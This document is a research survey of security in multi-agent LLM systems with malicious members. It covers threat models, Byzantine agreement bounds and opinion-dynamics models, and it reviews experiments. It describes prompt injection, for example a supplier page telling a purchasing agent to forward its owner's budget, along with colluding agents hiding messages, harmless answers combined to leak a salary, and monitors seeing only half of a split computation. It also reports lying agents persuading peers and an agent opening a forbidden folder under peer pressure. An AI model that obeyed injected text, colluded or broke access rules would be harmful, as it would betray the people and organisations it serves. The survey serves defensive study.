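# Studying agent societies with malicious participants: methods and open problems

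## Agent societies, malicious participants and what counts as secure

An agent society is a set of AI agents that pursue different goals or serve different owners, and that affect one another through messages or a shared environment. Most recent work concerns LLM agents, which are programs whose actions are chosen by a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text). These agents usually have tools, such as a web browser, and a memory that lasts beyond a single task. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that robots from separate agencies could coordinate after a disaster, and that the supply-chain agents of rival firms could plan deliveries together while each keeps its owner's data private.

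A malicious participant is a member that works against the society's purpose, whether its builder designed it to, its owner ordered it to, or an outsider took it over. Researchers who study these societies want to know how much damage malicious members can do, and how to find this out before the damage happens.

### One owner or many

A software company might run a team of five agents, made up of a planner, three programmers and a reviewer. One operator picks the models, writes the instructions, can read every message and can switch off any member. An open population has no such operator. Its members belong to many owners, they come and go, and nobody has a complete record of their messages to each other.

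Ko and colleagues base their argument on this difference. Defences designed for a single owner's team tend to rely on a common point of trust, such as one log of all messages or one overseer who can replay the traffic, but privacy rules forbid companies from sharing their logs wholesale. The paper describes seven resulting challenges and proposes three measures for each, one or two of which are shown in the table.

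| Challenge | What can go wrong | Proposed measures (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted grouping | A newcomer with a hidden backdoor joins a temporary team | Share of agents that pass identity and behaviour checks |
| Collusion | Agents of different owners coordinate through hidden messages | Anomaly score for unusual gains; share of decisions made without peers |
| Conflicting incentives | An agent withholds information to favour its owner | Share of detected goal conflicts that the system resolves |
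| Self-tuning | A corrupted reward in one company spreads as agents learn from each other | Delay between a change and its detection |
| Lost provenance | Nobody can trace a bad decision back to the false input | Share of events with a complete trace |
| Context bypass | Harmless answers from several agents add up to a secret | Share of attack prompts that filters stop; share of harmless prompts they stop by mistake |
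| Confidentiality and integrity | A patient alters a prescription that came out of an encrypted pipeline, and no vendor can prove it | Share of messages with both encryption and authentication |

This is a position paper with no measurements. It suggests that operators put the measures on a dashboard and halt the system when one drops below, say, 0.9, because every measure is a ratio. Not all of them are ratios (a detection delay is a length of time), but the bigger problem is that several require information that isn't available in an open population, such as the total number of events, which is needed to compute the share with a complete trace.

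### Four kinds of bad member

Some members of an agent society are malicious by design. Attackers have tried to plant models with hidden backdoors in public repositories, where a team may choose one as a useful specialist.

Other members start out honest but are later compromised, meaning that somebody takes them over. Attackers often do this by prompt injection, placing text where an LLM agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a purchasing agent might open a supplier's web page to check a price and find an instruction to forward its owner's budget. The attack can work because the model receives both the owner's instructions and the supplier's page as text and has no dependable way to separate them. Since agents also read each other's messages, a compromised agent can then inject others.

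Members can also be faulty or merely self-interested. A faulty member misreads a document or invents a figure without anyone intending it. Self-interested members can harm the joint task while doing their jobs, as when a financial agent and a healthcare agent from two companies each withhold information because that suits their owners.

These cases can look the same from the outside. A wrong delivery date might be a lie, a relayed injection, an error or a bargaining move. But the remedies differ, and so does what an experiment can show. A faulty agent's errors aren't aimed at particular decisions, whereas a malicious agent can save its one lie for the decision that matters most, so a society that tolerates random errors may still fail after a few well-chosen ones. Distributed computing avoids having to diagnose the cause by using the concept of a Byzantine fault, in which a member may behave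 in any way, including telling different members different things.

### What a threat model states

The claim that an agent society is secure is incomplete without a threat model, which is a description of who attacks, what they can do and know, and what the defenders want to protect.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an unusually complete threat model. The attacker is an agent that asks several defending agents questions in ordinary language, one at a time. Each defender holds a table that is harmless alone, such as customer numbers with names, or customer numbers with purchases. The defenders must protect a fact that no single table contains but that follows from several together. The attacker cannot look inside the defenders, but it is given a correct plan of which questions to ask. The experiment therefore approximates the most that could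 leak to an attacker who plans perfectly, which may be much more than an ordinary attacker would get.

Classical threat models describe an attacker's identity, motive, capability and opportunity. A 2025 research agenda for multi-agent security, revised in 2026, adds several dimensions for attackers that are agents or control one.

Malicious agents differ in the source of their intent. A human may have given the agent a harmful goal, the behaviour may have emerged from training, or a human may have set a broad aim and left the agent to fill in the rest. The damage can be identical in all three cases, but controls on who may use the agent only help when the intent comes from the human user, and changes to training only help when it comes from training. Agents also differ in autonomy, meaning how much they do without human direction. Automated attacks are much older than AI agents, but an autonomous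 agent, unlike a script that repeats the same steps, can try something else when a defence stops it.

An attacker's position is its place in the topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom, while its reach is how far the effects of its attack travel once other members pass them on. An agent with two neighbours has a poor position but may still have a long reach if both forward whatever they receive.

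An attacker who can write to shared memory can affect every agent that later reads the malicious entry, including agents that join after the attacker has gone, whereas a malicious message has to reach an agent at the time of the attack. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) identifies network structure, routing rules and memory sharing as the factors that determine how fast compromise spreads, and adds that undoing the damage is much harder than in a single-agent system.

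The last assumption is about how the malicious members coordinate. Security engineers usually assume the worst case, in which one powerful adversary controls them all. A defence that holds against this adversary also holds against independent saboteurs, because a single controller could have ordered anything they might do. But the assumption may call for far more protection than the actual attackers warrant. In agent societies, colluding members can also recruit or compromise others over time, so a threat model with a fixed number of malicious members may describe only the start of an attack.

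To fill gaps in current tests, the agenda also calls for benchmarks with several real agents, each of which sees only part of the situation, and with attackers and defenders that adapt to each other over long periods. It warns that some harm involves no attacker and arises from interactions among agents that nobody corrupted.

### Safe members, unsafe society

Suppose a contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department. The agent is allowed to release statistics, so it gives the figure without naming the employee. The contractor then asks the personnel agent who earns the most in that department and gets the name. The two answers together reveal that employee's salary, although neither agent disclosed it alone.

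This example from Ko and colleagues is the clearest case of non-compositionality, in which agents that are each safe alone form an unsafe society. One measure they propose, the share of attack prompts that a filter stops, would look excellent here even though the society is unsafe, because neither question is an attack.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the pattern to its smallest form. In the terms of the salary case, let u₁ be knowing the top salary, u₂ knowing who earns it, and f knowing a named person's pay, which is forbidden. A single rule says that whoever holds both u₁ and u₂ obtains f. Write cl(A) for everything one can obtain from a set A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

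cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Two agents can each pass a safety check on their own and still be unsafe together. Spera acknowledges that this is well known in computer security, where researchers have spent decades studying how privileges combine. The paper adds a test for groups. A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it leads to something forbidden but no longer does so when any one capability is removed. A coalition is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain such a set. Checking a coalition against a complete list of these sets is quick, but deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

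Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tool-using agents and found "and" dependencies of this kind in 42.6 percent of them. The runs recorded ordinary work, where booking a flight, for example, needs both a price and a visa check, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations lead to something forbidden. The test also needs a complete list of capabilities and rules, and it assumes that the members share everything they have.

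Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue against certifying agents one at a time. Their example uses senders and receivers, each with a built-in number. Sender i transmits the number i and stops. Receiver j runs a dangerous program if the number j arrives, and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is harmless alone, and a pair is dangerous only when the numbers match. Suppose a list of certified agents existed such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are a safe pair, so both must be on the list. For the same reason, sender 2 and receiver 1 must be on it too. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 are both certified, even though together they run the dangerous program, so no such list can exist.

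That proof depends on the word "exactly". A stricter certificate, which rejected every agent that would run a dangerous program after any message, would exclude all the receivers, but it would also exclude some safe pairs. Franco and Gershenson describe another construction that defeats even this certificate. One agent runs a harmless program and sends the output to a second agent, which runs another harmless program on it, and the two steps in sequence compute what the dangerous program computes. A monitor on either agent sees only a harmless half. A monitor that reads both could in principle put the halves together, and a team's single owner can arrange this, but an open population usually cannot. Even for a monitor that sees every agent, the number of steps can grow quickly as agents are added. If exhaustively checking one agent takes up to N steps, the corresponding bound for n agents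 is Nⁿ.

Something similar happens in the lower-level protocols that agents use to call tools and delegate work. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a client that trusts one server, which passes requests on to a second server without telling the client. Text injected at the second server then reaches the client as if it came from the trusted one.

### Measuring security and what it costs

The usual measures of security come from tests of single agents. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for prompt injection, pairs ordinary user tasks with attacks and defines three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met, and that goal has to be fixed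 in advance.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) keeps these definitions and adds the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. This measure is useful when an attacker can retry. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

It also matters how far an attack spreads through a society. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) separates the current infection rate from the cumulative rate, which is the share of agents infected at least once so far and never falls. Because the current rate falls as agents recover, a society can look healthy at the end of a run even if every member worked for the attacker at some point.

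Time to recovery has the least settled definition of the measures. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes recovery as a return to a secure and functional state. Both conditions are needed because a society may resume work with a poisoned entry still in its memory. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists a measure that counts the multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from early errors by itself, but this doesn't measure how long recovery took. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) instead divides the extra work that recovery requires by the work that remained when the disruption occurred. For comparing societies, the simplest usable definition is the time from the first compromise until both utility and the share of affected members are back within limits set beforehand.

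The last measure is the breaking point, the smallest number of malicious members k at which the society's utility U(k) drops below a chosen floor. It depends on which positions the malicious members hold and whether they collude, so a single figure without a threat model is close to meaningless. It also assumes that members can be counted. In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many false identities to prevent this.

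Low attack success is easy to achieve if nothing else matters, since an agent that refuses every request is immune. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, for reporting attack success but not utility, so readers can't tell how much utility a defence sacrifices. The invented figures below, for a society of twenty agents with one malicious member, illustrate the problem.

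| Defence | Tasks done of 100, no attack | Tasks done of 100, under attack | Attack success rate | Peak share of members affected | Rounds to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 55 | 40% | 60% | 12 |
| Members screen every message | 70 | 62 | 8% | 15% | 4 |
| Members ignore other owners' agents | 30 | 30 | 0% | 5% | 0 |

Screening cuts attack success to a fifth and costs 20 tasks in every 100 when all is quiet. Whether that is a good bargain depends on two things outside the table. Let p be the share of the time that an attack is under way, with one attempt per task, and let h be the harm of a successful attack, counted in lost tasks. Without a defence the society nets 90 − 35p − 40ph per 100 tasks, and with screening 70 − 8p − 8ph. Screening is better when

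p > 20 / (27 + 32h).

If a successful attack does no harm beyond the spoiled work (h = 0), screening is worthwhile only when attacks are under way at least about 74 percent of the time. That threshold falls to 6 percent if each successful attack does as much harm as ten lost tasks.

Some benchmarks combine the columns into one score. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, takes the harmonic mean of safety and performance without attack, which gives a low score to a system that is good at only one of them. If safety is 100 minus the attack success rate, the three rows score 72, 80 and 46. The isolated society rightly scores lowest. But screening scores higher than no defence regardless of p and h, and the calculation above shows that screening is not better for everyone, so the separate columns are more useful.

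The trade-off between blocking misuse and serving legitimate requests also appears in experiments. Patil and colleagues ran 119 scenarios, some in which the combined answers would expose a secret and some in which they would serve a legitimate purpose. Defenders that only reasoned step by step blocked just 31 to 39 percent of sensitive questions with two of the three models tested, and legitimate requests succeeded 64 to 76 percent of the time. When each defender also tried to infer the questioner's goal, blocking rose to between 89 and 97 percent, but legitimate success fell to between 53 and 62 percent. In a third arrangement, defenders pooled their histories of questions and answers and voted, with a single vote enough to refuse. This blocked 86 to 90 percent of sensitive questions and kept legitimate success at 66 to 70 percent. It offers the best balance of the three, but it requires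 defenders to share their records, which is much easier among one company's agents than among those of rival companies.

### Where the evidence comes from

The study of these societies draws on four older fields. Researchers in distributed computing study how machines can agree when some fail or send false information. Trust research provides rules for deciding whom to deal with based on past conduct. Social simulation provides ways to model crowds, and AI security provides the attacks on language models. Researchers in each field have their own idea of what counts as evidence.

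Researchers can prove theorems about what attackers within stated limits cannot achieve and what defences cannot guarantee. Formal models of trust let them calculate when cheating benefits an agent under a given reputation system, a rule that turns records of past dealings into a score. With rule-based simulations, they can vary the topology or the number of bad members thousands of times and see how far compromise spreads, but the results are informative only if the rules resemble real conduct. They can also replace the rules with actual models by adding a malicious agent to a small team of LLM agents and measuring the harm it does. Larger and longer experiments can show whether anything new appears with scale and time. All these methods use artificial settings, so researchers need separate evidence of external validity, which is whether a finding made in one setting holds in others.

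Adversarial testers look for an attack that works, ideally as an adaptive attacker would, by learning the defence and adjusting to it. A successful attack proves that the society can fail, but testers who find none may only have run out of ideas. Observers of open platforms can see what agents do outside experiments, though they rarely know who is behind each agent. Investigators who reconstruct an incident from logs and messages try to establish attribution, meaning which agent or group of agents caused a given harm.

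## Theorems on agreement and influence when some members lie

A theorem covers every attack its assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, which no experiment can do. The useful theorems for agent societies are about whether honest members can agree on one decision while others lie to them, and how far a single member can shift everyone's opinion. Most of these theorems are decades older than LLM agents, so their assumptions may not fit such agents.

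### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, presented the problem of agreement as a story about an army. A commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. A solution must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

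In an agent society, members take turns as the commander, who reports something, such as a price or a vote, to the rest. The simplest version of the problem assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that members notice when a message is missing. A traitor can send any content, including different content to different members.

Suppose there are three generals, one of them a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and then Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Two situations could produce these messages:

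- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying. By condition 2, Lieutenant 1 has to attack.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 cannot tell these situations apart, so he must obey the commander's direct order and attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. In the second situation, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats, which violates condition 1. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep lying consistently.

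Lamport and colleagues extend this result to larger groups by contradiction. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would work, and three generals would have solved a problem that three generals cannot solve. Tolerating f Byzantine members therefore requires

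n ≥ 3f + 1

members in total, which means four for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. Settling for approximate agreement doesn't lower the number. If the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, the bound is the same.

Four generals are also enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each follows the majority of his three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they make the same choice. With f traitors, the protocol takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows from 9 for one traitor to 156 for two and 3,609 for three, though later protocols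 need far fewer.

If the generals have signatures that nobody can forge, the bound disappears and they can meet the two conditions however many of them are traitors. If a treacherous commander sends "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to another, the two find out when they compare letters, because both carry his signature. They then follow a rule agreed in advance, such as to retreat.

Signatures help agent societies less than it may appear. They stop a liar from misquoting others, but a compromised agent can sign false statements with a genuine key. If the members then vote, they still need an honest majority. Signatures also don't show that two keys belong to different owners, so an attacker with enough false identities can make the member count n meaningless. Even a perfect protocol ensures only that honest members act on the same information, which may be false. Lamport and colleagues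 point out that if a faulty sensor supplies bad data, a protocol can at best ensure that every processor uses the same bad data.

### One member that never changes its mind

Many groups of agents discuss a question instead of running a voting protocol, and each agent revises its view after reading the others'. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest model of this process in 1974. Each member i holds an opinion xᵢ, expressed as a number, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, its own included:

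xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where the weights wᵢⱼ are not negative and add up to 1 for each member.

Suppose three agents are deciding whether to accept a supplier, with 0 meaning no and 1 meaning yes. One agent holds 1 and never moves. The other two start at 0 and give all three opinions equal weight. The honest pair always share the same opinion x, which changes according to

x(t+1) = (1 + 2x(t)) / 3.

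The two honest agents move from 0 to 1/3, then to 5/9, then to 19/27, and approach 1. Their distance from the stubborn agent shrinks by a third each round, so after ten rounds they are at about 0.98. If the stubborn agent had averaged like the others, all three would have stopped at 1/3.

The honest agents eventually converge to the stubborn agent's opinion, even though it counts for no more than anyone else's. A larger honest majority only slows this down. With 99 honest agents and equal weights, the distance between their opinions and the attacker's shrinks by 1 percent per round, so they are halfway to the attacker's view after 69 rounds. A single stubborn agent can therefore bring a group of any size to its view, and the model has no equivalent of the one-third threshold in the Byzantine generals problem.

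The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed the rule so that each member keeps a share g of its weight on its starting opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = g xᵢ(0) + (1 − g) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

If the honest pair keep half their weight on their starting view of 0, their view x settles where x = ½ × (1 + 2x)/3, which gives x = 0.25. More generally, if they keep a share g of their weight on that starting view, they settle at (1 − g)/(1 + 2g), which is 0.5 when g is one quarter and 0.75 when g is one tenth.

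This protection also prevents honest members who start with different views from reaching agreement. For example, two honest agents on their own, starting at 0 and 0.6 with g = ½ and equal weights, end at 0.15 and 0.45.

### Discarding extreme views

Engineers who work on networks of sensors and robots have another remedy, called resilient consensus. Each member assumes that at most F of its neighbours are malicious. In every round it discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are F or fewer. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), the rule's main advantage is that a member doesn't need to know which neighbours are malicious or what the rest of the network looks like.

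In the example with three agents and F = 1, each honest agent discards the stubborn agent's 1 and stays at 0. But suppose the honest agents start at 0 and 0.6, and the attacker reports 0 to the lower agent and 1 to the higher one. The lower agent discards the 0.6, the higher agent discards both values it receives, and neither ever changes its value. The attacker has prevented agreement by telling each agent something different, as in the three generals problem.

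Larger groups can avoid such deadlocks if their network is robust enough. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) states that the discarding rule brings the honest members to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest member has more than F malicious neighbours. A member discards at most 2F values per round, so one with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group keeps at least one outside value. If everyone can message everyone, five members satisfy the robustness condition for F = 1 and four don't. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. It can't be weakened to 2F-robustness in general, because some 2F-robust networks fail to reach agreement, according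 to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022).

A network can be highly connected and still fail to reach agreement. Zhang and colleagues describe two equal groups in which each member is linked to everyone in its own group and to exactly one member of the other. Disconnecting this network would require removing half of all its members. But if one group holds the value a and the other holds b, every member discards the one value it receives from the other group, and the groups never agree, even with no attacker present. Two companies whose agents each have one contact at the other firm would form such a network. This case is unusual, since the common types of random network become robust at about the same density at which they become well connected. But checking whether a particular network is robust is coNP-complete, like the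 capability test in Spera's paper, and in an open population nobody has a full map of the network.

The rule also relies on opinions being single numbers, because otherwise it is unclear which ones are extreme. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) mentions extending it to vectors by applying it to each component separately. Suppose three honest agents each want to give the whole budget to a different project, so their opinions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With F = 1 and equal weights, the first agent moves to (½, 0, 0), which nobody proposed and which leaves half the budget unspent. Some methods keep the result between the honest opinions, but they require a lot of computation.

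### A stubborn agent among language models

*When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (idw, September 2026), a press release carried by a German science news service, describes work by Samira Abedini and colleagues at CISPA, a research centre for information security. Abedini compares the attacker to a neighbour who keeps telling everyone that you are noisy at night. The attacker only argues through the normal channels, without hijacking other agents or altering instructions.

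*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the paper behind the press release, applies the Friedkin–Johnsen model to LLM agents. In its setup, the attacker never changes its opinion, all honest agents respond to others in the same way, and the weights stay fixed throughout the discussion. An honest agent's final opinion is then a mixture of its own starting view and its neighbours' opinions. The neighbours' share, written ψ, is ½ in the example above that ended at 0.25.

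The paper derives how large ψ must be for the attacker to dominate, meaning its starting opinion determines more than half of the group's average final opinion. For six agents that give equal attention to all their neighbours, the formulas give the thresholds below. The last column shows how often the attack worked in experiments with groups of six.

| Attacker's position | Attacker dominates if ψ exceeds | Measured attack success rate |
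|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.40 | 65% |
| Anywhere, if all are connected | 0.77 | 33% |
| Outer point of a star | 0.87 | 24% |

"Dominates" overstates the attacker's influence in small groups, because the average includes the attacker's own opinion. In the three-agent example, the two honest agents stop at 0.25 and the average is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5. This puts the attacker on the threshold even though both honest agents still lean towards no.

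Adding honest members weakens the attacker if the attacker's share of attention falls as the group grows. In a fully connected network where every agent gives equal attention to all the others, the attacker's influence tends to zero, but it never vanishes if the attacker is persuasive enough to hold a fixed share of attention. An attacker at the centre of a star keeps its influence however large the group grows, because the outer members hear nobody else.

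The experiments used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 200 multiple-choice questions on common sense and on choosing software tools. One agent received instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The agents discussed each question for ten rounds and reported in every round how likely they thought each option was. The attack's success rate is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker.

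The fitted model accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' reported opinions, even though the agents were never told to average anything. When fitted only to the first rounds, it still accounted for 77 to 97 percent of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. This second result is impressive but somewhat overstates the model's predictive power, because opinions usually settle within ten rounds and a forecast that simply repeated round 7 might also do well. The ranking of the three positions is better evidence, since the theory predicted it and it held across the model families.

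The paper also tests a defence that lowers the attacker's weight. The system's owner asks the agents ten questions with known answers, gives each agent a trust score based on its accuracy, and shows the scores to the other agents. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, this reduced the attack success rate from 9 to 2 percent. But an attacker that answered the ten questions correctly and then began to lie succeeded 95 percent of the time, far more often than with no defence. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions reduced this to 15 percent. The defence also needs a central owner who knows some of the right answers, which an open population doesn't have.

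### Agreement when members write free text

A majority vote requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Lamport and colleagues could take this for granted, because working processors that run the same program on the same input produce the same output. LLM agents usually produce different outputs, even when they agree. If Tuesday is the 4th, one honest agent might write "deliver on Tuesday" and another "the 4th works best", and a program that compares the texts would count two different votes. Another model could judge whether the answers mean the same thing, but it would have to read text that an attacker may have written, so it would be vulnerable to prompt injection.

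Researchers can avoid the problem by making the agents choose from a list, as in the stubborn-agent experiments, or by turning texts into scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses scores. Some agents write answers, and others score every answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The system then combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to each scorer's set of scores, because a minority of absurd scores cannot move it very far.

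On one question, the researchers used eight honest scorers and added malicious ones that gave full marks to a malicious answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six malicious scorers, but chose the malicious answer with seven, even though honest scorers were still in the majority. This may be partly because the honest scorers disagreed so much. They gave one correct answer anywhere from 19 to 100 points out of 100, and a wrong answer was ranked above two correct ones. The geometric median limits the damage from outliers, but when honest scores are this scattered, malicious scores are not necessarily outliers.

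*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether LLM agents can reach agreement by talking, without a set protocol for doing so. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. The group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the honest agents' starting numbers, and the discussion ended early if two thirds of the members voted to stop. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another.

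In 600 runs without any attacker, the groups reached valid agreement 41.6 percent of the time. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 percent. Groups of four agreed more often than groups of sixteen. Mentioning in the instructions that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. An ordinary program would solve this attacker-free version in one round by having every agent adopt the smallest number.

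The researchers then added between one and four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because the honest agents ran out of time. They rarely settled on an invalid number. These attackers were weaker than the traitors in the generals problem, since they had to send the same message to everyone. But their votes counted towards the two thirds needed to stop, so four attackers in a group of twelve could block stopping unless all eight honest agents voted for it. The theorem guarantees agreement only to members who follow a suitable protocol, so the results are consistent with it. They show that these models don't invent such a protocol themselves. However, both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers tried only one attack strategy.

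Stronger models have similar trouble. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a professor's agent arrange a meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants. They ran each set-up ten times, either with GPT-5.4 for all agents or with Claude Opus 4.8 for the professor's agent and GPT-5.4 for the rest. In a group chat that delivered all messages to everyone in the same order, honest groups with three assistants booked a meeting in 90 percent of runs with either choice of models. Honest groups with five assistants succeeded in 60 percent of runs with GPT-5.4 alone and 80 percent with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then replaced one assistant's agent with one that answered promptly but always had an excuse. With three assistants, the groups then booked a meeting in none of the runs with GPT-5.4 alone and in 30 percent of those with Claude Opus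 4.8.

This saboteur sent everyone the same messages and never went silent. It succeeded because nobody had told the agents how many assistants had to attend, so the professor's agent kept waiting or cancelled meetings it had already booked. A Byzantine protocol fixes the required number of participants in advance, which suggests that better rules would do more than better models to prevent some of these failures.

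### Copies that fail together

The bound n ≥ 3f + 1 allows any combination of at most f faulty members. Whether that limit is realistic depends on how independent the members are, and agents that run on the same model are not very independent.

A group of ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones. Suppose a hostile message has a 10 percent chance of winning over each agent. If the agents respond independently, it wins over four or more about 1.3 percent of the time. If they are copies that respond alike, it wins over all ten 10 percent of the time. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their instructions and memories differ and their outputs are partly random.

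One can apply the bound to models instead of agents. If a society uses three models in equal numbers and one of them fails, a third of the members are faulty, which is too many. A society needs four models in equal numbers to survive the failure of one, and the other three must not share the weakness that made it fail. Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a consultation on the security of agents, reports that the models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score similarly on measures of reliability. Similar scores don't prove that the models fail on the same inputs, but they give no reason to assume that they fail independently. The response adds that one agent's unreliable output can become an accepted premise for the agents that read it, so even different models can share an error.

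### A fault bound for members who can be persuaded

Lamport's generals are either loyal or treacherous, and messages cannot change which they are. LLM agents do change their minds in response to messages, which is why people have them discuss things. In the fully connected groups of *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, one of the six agents was an attacker, the most that the bound permits in a group of that size. The attacker's success rate was 33 percent, so on average between one and two of the five honest agents ended up defending the wrong answer. Counting the attacker, between two and three agents were then defending it, which is more than the bound permits.

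An agent persuaded by a liar may still follow the protocol and tell everyone the same thing, so it is not necessarily Byzantine. The group can then reach agreement, though possibly on the wrong answer. In another experiment by Chugh and colleagues, an agent falsely claimed that one of the other agent's appointments had been cancelled. The deceived agent changed its calendar in every run with GPT-5.4, and in 20 to 30 percent of the runs with Claude Opus 4.8, for which the researchers had not tuned the attack. It remained honest even when it did what the liar wanted. If the message had contained an instruction to deceive others and the agent had obeyed, it would have become fully Byzantine.

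The opinion models may treat persuasion too simply. Their weights are never negative, so arguing for a view can only move others towards it. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes a 2026 experiment by the security company Check Point in which arguments had the opposite effect. An agent needed a file from a folder it was forbidden to open, while ten scripted teammates posted messages on a shared board. When teammates argued for breaking the rule, the share of runs in which the agent broke it fell from 33 percent to between 9 and 17 percent. When the agent saw teammates reverse their own positions, the share rose from 44 percent with no reversals to 98 percent with eight. A model with fixed, non-negative weights can't reproduce both results. The experiment tested only one AI model in one scenario, but it suggests that an attacker's influence depends on the kind of message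 it sends as well as on its position and persistence.

The field lacks a fault bound for members who can be persuaded. Distributed computing has theorems about faults that move from one member to another, but they assume a cap on how many members are faulty at any one time, and persuasion could break that cap. A new theorem would take the number of members that are malicious at the outset and state how large the society must be, and how its members must be connected, to keep fewer than a third of them faulty until the decision is made.

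Such a bound would have to include time, which n ≥ 3f + 1 does not. The original protocol needs 34 rounds to tolerate 33 traitors among 100 generals. If the malicious side began with one member and doubled every round, it would have 64 after six rounds. A society can avoid this problem by having members commit to their votes before they read anyone else's, and by relaying the votes with ordinary code, which can't be persuaded. But this gives up the discussion, in which a member who is right might convince the others.

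If the members do talk, the theorem needs an upper limit on how far any message can move an honest agent. The Friedkin–Johnsen model takes the attacker's weight as given, but a real attacker chooses its words to increase that weight. Testers can measure how far the messages they have tried move a particular model. This gives only a lower bound on the limit, because an untried message may be more persuasive.

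## Formal models of trust and reputation

The theorems on agreement state how many liars a society can tolerate, but they don't identify the liars. A purchasing agent choosing among twenty sellers needs to estimate how likely each one is to behave well in the next deal. Most formal models treat trust as this probability, estimated from past dealings. Reputation is the same kind of estimate, but it also draws on other members' experience.

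Reputation is meant to deter cheating as well as predict it. Suppose two agents each gain 1 from an honest deal. If only one cheats, it gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. In the lecture course *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) considers a population in which everyone can see who has cheated and refuses to cooperate with cheats. An agent that cheats then gains an extra 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, so it does at least as well by staying honest if δ is at least ½. If 100 agents meet at random and remember only their own dealings, an agent meets a partner it cheated only once in 99 rounds on average, and δ has to be at least 0.99. A public record can therefore keep much less patient agents honest.

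### Counting good and bad dealings

The simplest estimate comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. Assume that each seller has a fixed but unknown probability of dealing honestly, and that before any evidence arrives every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r good and s bad dealings, the expected value of that probability is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A newcomer scores ½, and a seller with seven good dealings and one bad one scores 0.8.

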